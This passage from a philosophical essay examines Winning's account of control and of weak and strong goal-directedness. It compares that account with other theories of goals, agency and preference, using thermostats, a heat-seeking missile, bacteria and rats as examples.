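Some uses of "control" do bring purposes into an explanation, as Winning shows with fumarase, an enzyme involved in respiration. A biologist might say that fumarase does whatever is best for respiration, and infer that it would react with a different molecule if that would help more. This isn't a mechanistic explanation, because "best" is a normative word. If the biologist says instead that fumarase helps to secure the goal of respiration, a later state is helping to explain an earlier one. The biologist could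 avoid this by saying that fumarase has, here and now, the ability to do whatever would help. But that implies the enzyme reacts in a certain way *because* that way is appropriate, which credits it with something like practical wisdom.

Winning calls control of this sort open-ended. An open-ended controller can influence things appropriately in an unlimited range of circumstances, and no well-defined input-output relation captures what it will do. Closed-ended control has a fully specified relation between a closed set of inputs and a closed set of outputs. Suppose a householder goes away in January and asks a neighbour to keep the pipes from freezing. If the furnace breaks, the neighbour may bring round an electric heater, ring a plumber or turn off the water and drain the pipes. The thermostat can only keep switching the broken furnace to "on". Winning thinks people usually mean open-ended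 control when they say a human being is in control of something.

A closed-ended mapping can change over time. The dissertation describes a computer keyboard with a switch between the QWERTY and Dvorak layouts, so that the same key gives different letters depending on the layout. Counting the switch's position as another input makes the mapping fully specified again.

Winning's main example of the difference is an invented dispute between two laboratories about the bacterium that adjusts its sensitivity by Weber's law. The bacterium is *E. coli*, and one can write the law as

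$$s \approx \frac{c}{b}$$

Here $b$ is the background level, $s$ is the sensitivity and $c$ is a constant. A small change $\Delta b$ then produces a response of about $c\,\Delta b / b$, so a rise from 100 to 110 units has the same effect as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100. Human vision adjusts in a similar way, which lets it work across ten orders of magnitude of light level.

Laboratory X can't work out how the bacterium's proteins make this adjustment, but its model of how the bacterium moves towards food includes them as a "Weber's law module". Laboratory Y objects that a module with unknown workings explains nothing. X replies that Weber's law is an evolutionary optimum, so anyone can predict what the module will do by calculating what would be best for the bacterium.

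Winning rejects X's reply and adds that real biologists wouldn't make it. A bacterium can't process enough information to consider what is optimal for it. But Winning also rejects Y's complaint, if X describes the module as adjusting sensitivity in line with Weber's law and not as optimising it. Researchers can still learn from this description which proteins do the job and at what stage, so they can predict what will happen if they interfere with the module. Following the philosopher Stuart Glennan, Winning holds that an explanation needs to be complete at only one level of the mechanism.

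The two descriptions of the module predict the same behaviour only when Weber's law is the best policy. Suppose an experimenter grows the bacteria in a medium where sensitivity proportional to $1/b^2$ would get them more food. A module that optimised would switch to the new rule, whereas one that merely follows Weber's law would continue to do so, and the bacteria would get less food than they could. Natural selection might eventually favour bacteria with a different module, but that would be a change in the population over many generations.

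It is less clear whether "open-ended" describes a kind of controller or a way of explaining one. Winning mostly treats it as a way of explaining. For example, a mechanistic account of a tug-of-war can leave out the players' desire to win and mention only the forces each team exerts on the rope, but the players still want to win. Winning also allows a mechanistic explanation to include guidance by goals if it details how the guidance comes about. So a complete account of the neighbour's brain might redescribe apparently open-ended control as an enormously complicated closed-ended mapping, but the neighbour would still have been trying to save the pipes.

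This limits the argument from mappings. Explaining a device by a closed-ended mapping shows that it can be explained without reference to a goal, but the device may still have one.

### Accounts that make goals part of control

Shepherd ties control to intention with the example of Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who closes his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings wildly and hits one. His intention caused exactly what he intended, but the home run wasn't an exercise of control. According to Shepherd, Frankie lacks the flexibility to do it again if the ball comes in an inch higher or a little faster, so Shepherd measures an agent's control by its success rate across varied circumstances.

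Winning can agree about Frankie without mentioning his intention. Frankie's eyes are shut, so the pitch doesn't affect his swing, and he isn't selecting different swings for different kinds of pitch. A bare mapping can't supply a success rate, because it doesn't define what counts as success. That matters for how much control somebody has, which is a separate question from whether they have any.

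Shepherd is also mainly concerned with the open-ended kind. The paper approvingly quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's description of advanced brains as "open-ended opportunistic controllers", which recruit whatever resources are available. In the later book *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) says explicitly that agents are not the only things with control, and that engineers and biologists use the word in much the same way. Shepherd adds that usage varies. The book offers an explication, a more exact notion that may be more useful for building theories, and does not try to capture what people already mean by the word. This removes most of the apparent conflict with Winning.

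Some of it remains, because Shepherd still says that a system with control is one whose behaviour can be modelled in terms of goal-states and processes that drive the system into them. It is very easy to meet this requirement if any goal-state will do. Given a mapping $f$, a modeller can choose the goal-state

$$G = \{(x, o) : o = f(x)\}$$

in which the output $o$ is whatever the mapping pairs with the input $x$. A working light switch is always in this state. It would have been in the corresponding state if an electrician had fitted it upside down, so the goal doesn't favour one way of working over another. If Shepherd requires something more substantial, then the light switch may not have control in Shepherd's sense although it is a controller in Winning's. They would agree about everything that the switch does.

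It is also uncertain whether adding an intention is enough to set control apart. *From causation to conscious control* (2023) argues that Shepherd's proposal fails to distinguish control from mere causation by an agent's mental states.

Sileno (2024) gives a different account in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, a paper on computers and law. Control requires a reference, meaning a point or region among a system's possible states or behaviours, and a direction, which settles whether the system is to reach the reference or avoid it. Sileno distinguishes control systems, which get their goals from a designer or a process of selection such as evolution, from agents, which can generate their own.

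So Sileno isn't using "control" for the open-ended kind, and even contrasts control with guidance, in which a computer weighs its instructions against other directives and may override them. Sileno's disagreement with Winning about closed-ended controllers is less direct than it looks, because Sileno identifies an entity's goal with its function in its surroundings and says that the goal "transcends the entity itself". If a shopkeeper used the house thermostat to switch on a sign in cold weather, the thermostat would have a new function and therefore a new goal, but its mapping from readings to "on" and "off" would be unchanged. Winning can accept that the goal has changed and still deny that the thermostat needed either goal to be a controller.

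One of Sileno's examples suggests that the requirement for a reference may be quite weak. In it, a simple computer endlessly prints whatever symbol it finds in its memory, while another agent changes the symbol. That agent controls the printing, and the only reference is the symbol to be printed. If a requested output is enough for a reference, then a light switch has one whenever somebody moves it. But then a reference is just a setting of the control parameter, which Winning's account already includes.

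In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They are concerned with what people stand to lose when they lose control, and point out that a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry. By their definition, nobody controls the sunrise, even if they want it and always get it, because it will happen whatever they do.

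Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve the goal. In one of their examples, somebody uses a thermostat connected to heating or cooling equipment to keep an office within 2 °C of 20 °C. The person, not the thermostat, sets the goal. Winning would call a digital thermostat a controller, and Chin and colleagues would say that the person is in control, and both can be true of the same office. Chin and colleagues even describe a mapping as part of the equipment. They take from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby the idea of a regulator (not in Winning's sense) that converts each disturbance it senses into an action to compensate for it.

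Being in control in Chin and colleagues' sense also differs slightly from Winning's open-ended control. It requires somebody who can set goals and change them, which a fixed mapping can't do, but the equipment that achieves the goals can be entirely closed-ended. They come closest to contradicting Winning when they write that a lorry's brakes can be said to have goals of their own, which the driver never set. Taken literally, this might mean that many of Winning's controllers have goals. But the remark concerns what an observer can say about the brakes, and they don't argue that the brakes would work differently if nobody said it.

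### Good mappings and bad ones

A critic might accept all of this and still object that control can go well or badly, and that without an end nothing makes one mapping better than another. The attic flap shows that the objection is serious. With three categories of weather and two settings, there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to fill in the table. Two give the flap the same setting in all weathers, so they select nothing. The other six meet Winning's conditions equally well. One of them shuts the flap in mild weather and opens it in frost and in heat, and Winning's conditions don't explain what is wrong with that.

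A controller's input-output mapping need not aim at anything. The householder complains that the perverse chip controls the flap but opens it at the wrong times. If the chip had come loose from the flap, the complaint and the repair would both be different. The chip is therefore a bad controller, which would be impossible if a device needed a good mapping to count as a controller.

Judging the mapping still requires a goal, but that goal can be the householder's. A neighbour who wanted to let out the summer heat would prefer a chip that shut the flap only in cold weather, and by that standard the original chip is poor. Shepherd's figures for a darts player called Bill show that the same throws can be bad, middling or good depending on what counts as success. Out of 100 throws, Bill hits the bullseye 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times.

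A homeostat is not an exception, although its set-point may look like a built-in standard by which a mapping is good if it makes the error smaller. A stored number doesn't determine whether the variable should move towards it or away from it. Engineers sometimes have to keep a turbine away from a speed at which its shaft would vibrate dangerously, and a controller might store that speed in order to avoid it. This is why Sileno needs a direction as well as a reference. The air conditioner example showed that the direction in which the temperature moves depends partly on the equipment, so the number in the chip can't determine what would count as a good mapping.

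In biology, a critic may want to know why an organism has one mapping when so many others were possible. Winning accepts that an answer can appeal to what is optimal, and regards such explanations as legitimate but not mechanistic. The benefit of Weber's law to *E. coli* may explain why bacteria with this module flourished. It doesn't explain how the module adjusts the sensitivity of the bacterium in front of us. (Winning calls the near-optimal result an accidental feature of the module. This is misleading if it suggests a coincidence, since selection may well have favoured the module for that result. The point is only that optimality isn't part of how the module works.)

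The objection is harder to answer if the critic asks what makes the pairing of weather with flap positions *the* mapping. The chip also changes the digits on a display, and the relay that drives the flap clicks. If only somebody's interest in ventilation picks out the flap, an end is needed to determine what the controller controls. One reply draws on Winning's account of causal pathways, an idea from the philosopher Lauren Ross, who describes a pathway as a sequence of steps along which something such as matter or energy flows, with much of the causal detail left out. One pathway runs from the thermometer to the flap, another runs to the display, and both exist whether or not anyone cares about the attic. An interest in ventilation explains why people talk about the flap, but the flap would be connected to the thermometer without it. A drawback of this reply is that Winning may have to say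 that the chip also controls the clicking of the relay, which hardly any engineer would mention.

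## Weak and strong goal-directedness

A guided missile's mapping can be as fully specified as a light switch's, but it is much more natural to say that the missile is pursuing something. Winning's two grades of goal-directedness, weak and strong, describe what some controllers have and a light switch lacks. Winning intends both grades to be facts about how a system works, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

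Winning sets aside two looser notions from the ethologist David McFarland. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour when it reaches its goal, though its surroundings largely determine how it gets there. A goal-seeking system makes progress towards a goal because of its own organisation or design. Winning objects that in both cases an outside observer may decide what the goal is. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is goal-achieving if boiling is its goal, but nothing in the kettle determines whether that is its goal.

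### Targeting

Weak goal-directedness requires at least targeting, which Winning defines as "a special type of coordination, in which two controllers are connected" so that one modulates the other. Modulating a controller means changing how it works, for instance by moving its set-point. The modulation must itself count as coordination, so the setting has to change steadily in one direction as the input rises. Winning calls such modulation aiming.

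Suppose that a sensor in the nose of a heat-seeking missile reads the bearing $\varphi$ of the hottest thing ahead, in whole degrees, with degrees to the right as positive. A guidance chip converts the bearing into a set-point $r$ for the tail fins. A separate fin controller compares $r$ with the fins' measured angle $y$ and sends a command $u$ to their motor:

$$r = g(\varphi), \qquad u = f(r - y)$$

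The function $g$ never decreases, so a hot spot further to the right never produces a weaker right turn. As the missile turns toward the hot spot, the bearing shrinks and the chip straightens the fins. Winning calls this guided targeting because the aiming continues over time and works together with negative feedback. The target is the aircraft whose engine produces the readings, and the missile is "locked onto" it.

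These equations have the same form as those for a ship's power steering, and nothing in them refers to an aircraft. But the missile has more than a bare mapping, because it is arranged so that its movements follow the position of a particular thing outside it. Winning regards this as the simplest way for a system to have "a perspective on which its behavior is directed at a robust object", and not merely at a control parameter.

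The missile need not represent the aircraft as its goal. Nor need it represent what it will do on arrival, what will follow, or whether the result would be good. If the pilot drops a flare hotter than the engine, the missile turns towards the flare, and no part of it detects an error.

Targeting can also be unguided, when the aim is fixed before or at the start of a movement and isn't corrected afterwards. One example is the frog's strike at a fly. Another, which Winning takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, is a male grouse that will copulate with a stuffed grouse in the right posture, because a single stimulus sets off the whole routine. Winning counts such behaviour as weakly goal-directed. The frog's strike is therefore less of a problem for Winning, who doesn't require feedback, than for Rosenblueth and colleagues.

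The cat waiting at the empty mousehole is a harder case, because the dissertation summarises weak goal-directedness as "tracking a detected object in the environment" and the cat has not detected a mouse. Winning would have to use something else, such as the cat's desires, to explain what it is waiting for.

The summary is also narrower than the definition. Power steering satisfies the definition of targeting, because one controller adjusts another's set-point in an orderly way. But it follows only the steering wheel, and it would be strange to call the wheel its goal. Winning says only that guided targeting *usually* leads to an effect on some specific object or location. Power steering falls outside weak goal-directedness only if the requirement includes a detected object, and Winning never explicitly says that it does.

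### A bacterium that doesn't steer

Burge counts swimming as action in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism covered in beating hairs, but not in *E. coli*. Critics have complained that Burge relies on intuition here. Winning's reason for treating the two differently is that *Paramecium* is capable of targeting and *E. coli* is not.

*E. coli* alternates between straight runs and tumbles, and each tumble leaves it pointing in a more or less random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. To see why this works, imagine a bacterium that can only swim up or down a gradient, at speed $v$, and is equally likely to go either way after a tumble. If its runs last $\tau_u$ seconds on average when it is heading up and $\tau_d$ when it is heading down, and the tumbles take no time, its average velocity up the gradient is

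$$v_{\text{drift}} = v\,\frac{\tau_u - \tau_d}{\tau_u + \tau_d}$$

If its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it, the bacterium approaches the food at a fifth of its swimming speed, but it never selects a direction. It detects whether conditions are improving, not where the food is, and it adjusts only how often it tumbles. It has nothing corresponding to the missile's $g$, which takes a bearing and sets a heading. In Rescher's terms, *E. coli* influences its direction without controlling it.

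When *Paramecium* feeds, it rotates so that the side with its gullet faces the food. Its orientation depends on where the food is, as targeting requires. However, Winning doesn't identify the two controllers, and it isn't obvious that one part of the cell locates the food while another turns the body. Not everything *Paramecium* does should count as targeting, either. When it bumps into an obstacle, it backs away and sets off at a new angle, which is closer to trial and error than to aiming.

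Someone who recorded only where the cells ended up might see no reason to distinguish the two kinds of cell, since both reach food more often than chance would allow. Winning has to reply that weak goal-directedness, like control, depends on how a system produces its results. This makes weak goal-directedness quite a specific notion, because it requires steering, and *E. coli* reaches food without steering.

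### What strong goal-directedness requires

Winning's definitions make weak and strong goal-directedness independent, so the strong kind is not the weak kind with something added, as the names might suggest. The dissertation summarises strong goal-directedness as "internal assignment of a utility, reward, or error value to detected outcomes of behaviors", where the system uses that value to change its own input-output mapping. This definition doesn't mention targeting. Winning uses a third label, "stronger" goal-directedness, for a system that combines the two by tracking an object and learning from experience how to get it.

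The attic flap can be made strongly goal-directed with a humidity sensor. Suppose a new chip tries out each of the six tables that make the flap respond to the weather. It gives each one a few weeks in comparable conditions, records the average humidity $h(m)$ under each table $m$, and keeps the best:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m h(m)$$

This chip scores outcomes and changes its mapping accordingly, but it doesn't aim the flap at anything. It is therefore strongly goal-directed without being weakly goal-directed. The missile is weakly but not strongly goal-directed, because if it missed and someone recovered it and fired it again, it would follow exactly the same rules.

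The learning chip also has a standard by which one mapping is better than another, which the original chip lacked. The perverse table that opens the flap in frost and heat now counts as a failure by this standard if it leaves the attic damp. The standard came from the builder, and if the builder had set the chip to maximise $h$, it would have learned to keep the attic as wet as possible. But once the chip is running, it applies the standard without anyone's help.

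A house thermostat is not strongly goal-directed in Winning's sense, although it calculates an error and Winning mentions error-detection as a sign of strong goal-directedness. Winning explains in a note that ordinary negative feedback uses the error to select a setting but doesn't change the rule for selecting settings, as feedback in a strongly goal-directed system does. *E. coli* comes closer to qualifying because its sensitivity changes with the background concentration, but it still falls short because that change doesn't depend on how successful its recent movements have been.

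A more powerful version of the learning chip is what engineers call an actor-critic system, which Winning discusses. The actor selects behaviour and the critic estimates how well things are going. After each step the critic sends out a single number, usually

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the estimated values of the situations before and after the step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. If $\delta$ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the system becomes more likely to do the same again in that situation. Winning compares the critic to the parts of a cell that monitor other parts. A strongly goal-directed system of this kind can therefore contain a standard by which one of its own parts does its job badly, which a light switch can't.

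None of this requires a model that predicts the result of each possible action. Winning isn't entirely consistent about this. When discussing the philosopher Helen Steward's account of agency, Winning describes strong goal-directedness as combining models of the environment with representations of value. The learning chip has no model of the attic, so it wouldn't fit that description. The summary is the better guide because it comes from the discussion in which Winning introduces the term and explicitly allows learning without such models. Even there, Winning says only that a system that modifies its behaviour by reward is "arguably" in the territory of strong goal-directedness.

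### Drives

The philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny calls an animal's motivation drive-based if the kind of situation the animal detects determines its behaviour, without the animal comparing what its possible actions would lead to. Preference-based motivation, which Winning requires for agency, does involve that comparison. Winning says that drive-based motivation corresponds to a type of strong goal-directedness.

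It isn't obvious why it should. A mapping from situations to behaviours, with no attention to results, sounds like the original attic flap. Consider the digger wasp, which in the traditional description catches a grasshopper and stores it in a hole through a series of fixed responses, each triggering readiness for the next. If the description is right, the wasp doesn't score any outcomes, and success doesn't change its responses. (Winning notes that the behaviour of real wasps may be less mechanical than this.)

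Thirst is a better fit. Dehydration makes an animal more sensitive to signs of water and more likely to approach and drink it. Once the animal has drunk enough, a puddle has little effect on it. One can treat the animal's shortage of water as an error value. Drinking reduces this error, and the size of the error changes how the animal responds to a puddle.

But a sceptic could count the shortage as one more input, like the position of a keyboard's layout switch. Then the animal's mapping from inputs to behaviour never changes, and thirst is ordinary negative feedback in a system with two sensors. Winning admits that it is hard to find a rule for when a controller is complex enough to have motivation, but suggests a test that is often useful. A motivational variable affects the mapping without varying in any simple way with the inputs or outputs. An animal's need for water probably passes,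 since it depends on hours of heat, exertion and drinking as well as on what the animal has just encountered. The difference between thirst and a thermostat then seems to be one of degree. An animal that also learns from drinking where to look for water next time meets Winning's definition more clearly.

### Is either grade necessary?

Weak goal-directedness isn't necessary for being a controller. A light switch is a controller by Winning's definition, but it has neither a second controller to aim nor a target. The digital house thermostat is another counterexample, for anyone who finds the light switch too trivial or follows Sileno in requiring a reference and a direction. It has a temperature to reach, but it doesn't track any object.

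Strong goal-directedness isn't necessary either. The missile shows this more persuasively than the light switch because it is sophisticated and plainly controls its fins. It also has a reference and a direction, since it acts to bring the target's bearing to zero, but it never changes its rules in response to how things turn out.

The table shows how Winning's conditions apply to these cases, assuming the thermostat, the power steering and the missile are digital. Where Winning gives no verdict, the entry is what the definitions seem to imply.

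| System | Controller? | Weakly goal-directed? | Strongly goal-directed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | Yes | No | No |
| Attic flap with a fixed table | Yes | No | No |
| House thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Watt governor | No, a regulator | No | No |
| Ship's power steering | Yes | Only if the wheel counts as a target | No |
| Heat-seeking missile | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attic flap that learns from humidity | Yes | No | Yes |
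| *E. coli* swimming towards food | Probably | No | No |
| *Paramecium* turning to feed | Probably | Yes, if it contains two suitable controllers | No sign of it |
| Digger wasp, as traditionally described | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |
| Thirsty animal that learns where to find water | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for living things are less certain than those for machines, because an engineer can look up how many controllers a missile has, but someone has to work out where one controller in a cell stops and the next begins.

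### Goal-directed without being a controller

In the table, only controllers are goal-directed in either sense. This follows from Winning's definitions, because targeting requires two controllers and strong goal-directedness involves changes to a controller's mapping. The result can be hard to believe in particular cases. If someone rebuilt the missile with analogue circuits whose voltages varied continuously, as in early heat-seeking missiles, it could fly the same path to the same aircraft. But its guidance system would be a regulator, so Winning would have to deny that it was even weakly goal-directed. Saying that only the digital missile is directed at the aircraft is odder than withholding the word "controller" from the analogue one on theoretical grounds.

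In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea separate goal-directedness from control much more thoroughly. They start from Nagel's criteria for a goal-directed system and add what they call field theory, which says that the system is directed by a larger structure surrounding it, a field, such as gravity or light.

They accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed. The gravitational field directs it towards the bottom, and the rock will get there from many starting positions, even if it strikes the wall on the way. But the rock controls no part of itself, so if they are right, a thing can be goal-directed without being a controller.

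Their example depends on a broad notion of goal-directedness. On their view, a swimmer caught in a rip current is goal-directed away from the shore, even while trying as hard as possible to reach it. They distinguish this swimmer from one who swims out to get away from noisy children, because the fields that do most of the directing in the second case, such as the brain states involved in wanting quiet, are inside the swimmer. The difference is real, but many people would say that only the second swimmer is directed at a goal.

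They also use "control" more broadly than Winning does. For them, A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in changes in B, a definition they take from Dennett, who attributes it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The rock does control something by that test, since the speed of its fall reliably affects the size of the splash. So the rock is a clear example of a goal-directed non-controller only if we combine their notion of goal-directedness with Winning's notion of control. Combining them is legitimate, but it shows that something can be goal-directed in their sense without being a controller in Winning's, not that Winning is mistaken about goal-directedness or control.

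Dung beetles provide better evidence for external direction. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung rolls it away from the pile in a straight line, over stones and through grass, before another beetle can steal it. It steers by the pattern of polarised light in the sky. Researchers found that beetles fitted with small shields that blocked their upward view could no longer navigate away from the pile. Babcock and McShea conclude that the beetle's internal mechanisms are necessary but that the guidance comes from the light.

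The experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but not that the light determines where the beetle goes, because the sky looks much the same from either side of the pile. *Field goals*, a conference abstract on the same theory, gives the example of a self-driving car that satellite signals guide to a waypoint. The same signals reach every car in the street, but the cars go to different places because each car's destination depends on something stored in the car. Similarly, the beetle's brain seems to store what researchers call a celestial snapshot, which lets it use the sky as a compass. A field may therefore be necessary for staying on course without determining which course is the right one.

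Babcock and McShea's field theory also leads them to the opposite conclusion from Winning about *E. coli*. They consider a bacterium in a food gradient goal-directed because the gradient directs its overall movement, even though no single tumble is aimed. Outside the gradient, nothing external directs it, and they say it then has more control over itself, though it may starve. On Winning's account, the bacterium has the same control over its tumbling in both places and isn't weakly goal-directed in either.

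### Other ways of drawing the lines

Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, distinguishes goals from mere functions by what makes a system act. A goal in the strict sense is an internal representation that regulates behaviour, like a set-point in control theory. The system compares the goal with the world and, if they don't match, looks for an action that will make the world match the goal. A mere function is an effect that causes a behaviour to persist, for instance through natural selection, without the system representing that effect.

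Castelfranchi puts what he calls anticipatory classifiers between the two. They have the form

$$\text{condition} \to \text{action} + \text{expectation}$$

An experienced driver brakes automatically and expects the car to slow down. A condition triggers the braking, so the expected result doesn't start it the way a goal would. But if the car does slow down, that reinforces the habit, and if it doesn't, the braking has failed. Castelfranchi calls these expectations "proto-goals" and thinks they explain why behaviour shaped by reward can look intentional when it isn't.

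Castelfranchi is concerned with minds, but applying the same test to simpler devices ranks them differently from Winning's grades. A thermostat that acts on a stored set-point has a goal by this test, although Winning counts it as neither weakly nor strongly goal-directed. The cheaper chip that gives the same outputs stores no set-point, so keeping the room at 20 °C would be at most its function. The learning flap is strongly goal-directed for Winning, but it has no representation of a dry attic to compare with the actual one. It only keeps whichever table has produced the lowest humidity. For Castelfranchi, that sort of reinforcement isn't enough for a goal, and it isn't enough even for a proto-goal unless the chip also forms an expectation about the humidity.

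Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, grade systems by how far their models extend in time. They use the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes a self-organising system as if it were making inferences about its surroundings. The system has a generative model $m$, which says how probable various observations $o$ are given hidden states of the world $s$. Its free energy is

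$$F = -\log P(o \mid m) + \mathrm{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o, m)\big]$$

The first term measures how surprising the observation is under the model. The second measures how far the system's estimate $Q(s)$ is from the best estimate the model allows. The second term is never negative, so $F$ is at least as large as the surprise. A system can reduce $F$ by revising its estimate or by acting so that its observations become less surprising.

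Some systems can be described as reducing only their present free energy. Others have models that include their own future actions, and they select actions by their *expected* free energy, which is how bad an action's outcome is expected to be minus the information the action is likely to provide. For example, someone with a hot cup of tea may take a small sip first, because it is unlikely to scald her and she can learn from it whether to add milk. Beni and Friston say that systems with such models have temporal depth, and they attribute advanced goal-directedness only to these systems.

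The cup of tea is at the bottom of their scale. They grant it a basic kind of goal-directedness because it moves towards the temperature of the room, but its rate of cooling depends only on the present difference in temperature. They also give evolution only the basic kind, because natural selection doesn't involve considering what would happen under a different action. They say that a single cell may lack the advanced kind, so the difference between *E. coli* and *Paramecium*, which is important to Winning, has no obvious place on their scale. The missile and the learning flap would probably have only the basic kind too, since neither works out the results of its alternatives. Winning's strong goal-directedness thus begins well below their main division, which is closer to the line between drives and preferences.

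Their proposal has the advantage of focusing on whether a system takes the future into account, which clearly matters. But they describe depth as an operational measure without calculating it for any of their examples. They also warn that the models are idealisations, and often say only that a system looks *as if* it plans. It is therefore uncertain whether depth is a fact about the system or about the best way to model it. Winning rejected McFarland's looser notions over much the same doubt.

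Whether a controller must be goal-directed has a different answer at the bottom of their scale. If cooling tea has a goal, then presumably so does the spring in a light switch, which snaps into one of two resting positions. Every controller would then be goal-directed in this basic sense, but so would the tea, and having a goal would no longer help to explain what makes something a controller.

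## What an intention requires beyond goal-directedness

Suppose Nora notices an open can of lemonade near her elbow and lifts it onto a shelf so that it won't spill. She means to move it, but neither grade of goal-directedness explains what meaning to do something involves. Babcock and McShea say explicitly that goal-directedness, on their theory, doesn't require intentionality. Winning reserves intentions for agents, and defines an agent as a control system that uses preferences about states of affairs to make choices. Winning presents this definition as a demanding reference point for comparing notions of agency, and doesn't claim that it is the only correct use of the word.

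### Selecting and choosing

Every controller selects, but Winning denies that every controller chooses. The distinction between selecting and choosing comes from the philosopher T. F. Daveney, who held that what people choose is always a state of affairs, and that they choose it because they consider it the best option.

Daveney imagined picking out a flower in a meadow and telling a friend that he had chosen it, though he had no plans to write a sonnet about it, decorate a room with it or do anything else with it. He thought it would be meaningless to say he had chosen it. He also thought that a carpenter who searches a heap of pliers for the long-nosed pair is only looking for something, whereas one who compares several tools and takes the most suitable is choosing. Someone who takes a face-down card from a conjuror isn't choosing, because nothing makes one card better than another.

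These are partly observations about an English word, and many conjurors do ask people to choose a card. Winning admits that neither of Daveney's conditions is obvious. One could also say that a thermostat selects the state of affairs in which the furnace is on, which would make the condition about states of affairs trivial. Winning replies that the condition concerns how the system represents its options. An animal that registered a banana only as a chance to eat could not take into account that another animal might eat it, or that it might be worth storing. It could have separate responses to food, to things worth storing and to slippery things, but it would need a further ability to treat all three as responses to the same banana.

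The can shows what this ability involves. If $c$ is the height of the can and $h$ is the height of Nora's eyes, the can appears at a height

$$v = c - h$$

relative to her eye level. She could increase $v$ by 30 cm by raising the can or by lowering her head. If she only wanted a certain view, ducking would be enough. But she wants the can to be on the shelf, so her preference is about $c$. Moving her arm changes $c$ only while she is holding the can, and she has to keep track of whether she is.

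For Winning, the mark of an agent is that it represents a state of affairs as something that can be under its control at some times and not at others. A thermostat doesn't represent what is under its control and what isn't.

Keeping track in this way allows the same content to play two roles. If the can is still on the desk, Nora is mistaken if she believes it is on the shelf, and has something left to do if she intends it to be there. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Winning says that in a simple controller, sensory states always describe, output states always direct, and the two never share contents. An agent's beliefs and intentions can share contents. According to Winning, a system's states must do so before we can explain its behaviour by its own reasons, without relying on the intentional stance (an observer's practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs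 and desires).

A thermostat's reading and set-point are both temperatures. The reading describes the room and the set-point helps direct the furnace, so even a thermostat seems to have a very small stock of contents common to describing and directing. Sharing contents is therefore probably not enough for agency. A thermostat more clearly lacks any comparison of what would happen if it ran the furnace with what would happen if it didn't.

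### Preference-based control

Winning calls control that depends on such a comparison preference-based. If $S$ is the present situation, $R(S,B)$ is the result that the agent expects from behaviour $B$, and $V$ is the value it places on results, the agent selects

$$B^* = \arg\max_B V(R(S,B))$$

A system with only drive-based motivation goes directly from $S$ to a behaviour. The attic flap that learns from humidity scores results only after they happen, whereas Nora compares a spill with a safe can before either happens.

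According to Winning, a preference is a feature of an agent's input-output mapping while the agent has it. It works like a rule that one state of affairs is to be selected over another whenever both are available. Economists sometimes define a preference as whatever a person's choices reveal, but Winning rejects this definition because a preference has to help explain a choice.

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine looked for preferences of this kind in rats. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with no lever present, they let the rats eat some pellets and made them sick with an injection of lithium chloride. After this had happened a few times, the rats refused the pellets. When the lever was available again, the rats were reluctant to press it, although no pellets came out during the test. They had never felt sick after pressing the lever,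 so they could not have learned to associate the two. They must have used their knowledge that the lever produced pellets.

Winning says that the rats perceived sickness and then treated it as something they could avoid. The pellets are a more direct example of shared contents, because a rat has to connect the pellets it ate before falling ill with the pellets it expects from the lever. It therefore has to use the same representation to recognise food and to decide what to do.

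In another experiment, Dickinson and Balleine trained rats to get carbohydrate by one behaviour and protein by another, without letting them eat their fill of either. Once the rats could eat as much as they wanted of one food, they worked only for the other. Sterelny pointed out that the rats need not have been comparing outcomes. A rat might have a separate drive for each food, each with its own information about what leads to what, and follow the stronger drive. Sterelny therefore also requires an agent to settle competition *between* its motivational systems by comparing outcomes. If Nora is thirsty and also worried about her papers, she must be able to weigh a drink against dry papers, instead of acting on whichever urge is stronger.

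Nobody could store a separate preference for every pair of outcomes. If outcomes differed in only 20 yes-or-no respects, there would be $2^{20}$ outcomes, or about a million, and about 550 billion pairs. Winning follows the philosopher John Pollock, who argued that an agent stores a limited set of basic values and works out its preferences from them as needed. In the simplest case, Nora would need only 20 numbers, one for each respect, and would add up those that applied. Real values can't all be added this way, because an open can and a wobbly desk are worse together than the sum of their separate values.

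### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Working out values in this way requires knowing what causes what, and Winning says that beliefs become necessary at this point. Sterelny defines a belief as a representation that is relevant to many behaviours but doesn't have the function of directing any particular one. Winning adds that its content must be something the agent could also prefer. People don't usually have preferences about the colour of the sky, but someone who found a set of buttons that changed it could form one.

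This condition seems too strict for some human beliefs. Nora can believe that 7 is prime, and it's hard to imagine a button that would give her a choice about it. Winning says an agent need not be able to imagine a means of control, but this doesn't help if no such means could exist. The condition is more plausible for beliefs about where cans and pellets are, the beliefs the account mostly relies on.

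Winning calls the goal-directedness of desires and intentions agential goal-directedness, and distinguishes desires from likings. Nora may like a tidy desk for years without tidying it, whereas a desire starts and sustains an effort to bring something about. Section 5.3.3 of the dissertation starts this account from weak rather than strong goal-directedness. A desire works like a missile's guidance, because it continuously adjusts one thing in response to another. It differs from mere targeting because the agent represents its goal as a state of affairs, tracks its progress through beliefs, and responds by updating its intentions. If a colleague moves the can to the windowsill, Nora forms a new belief about where it is and now intends to fetch it from there. The goal can also be something nobody could literally steer towards, such as a career or spiritual enlightenment.

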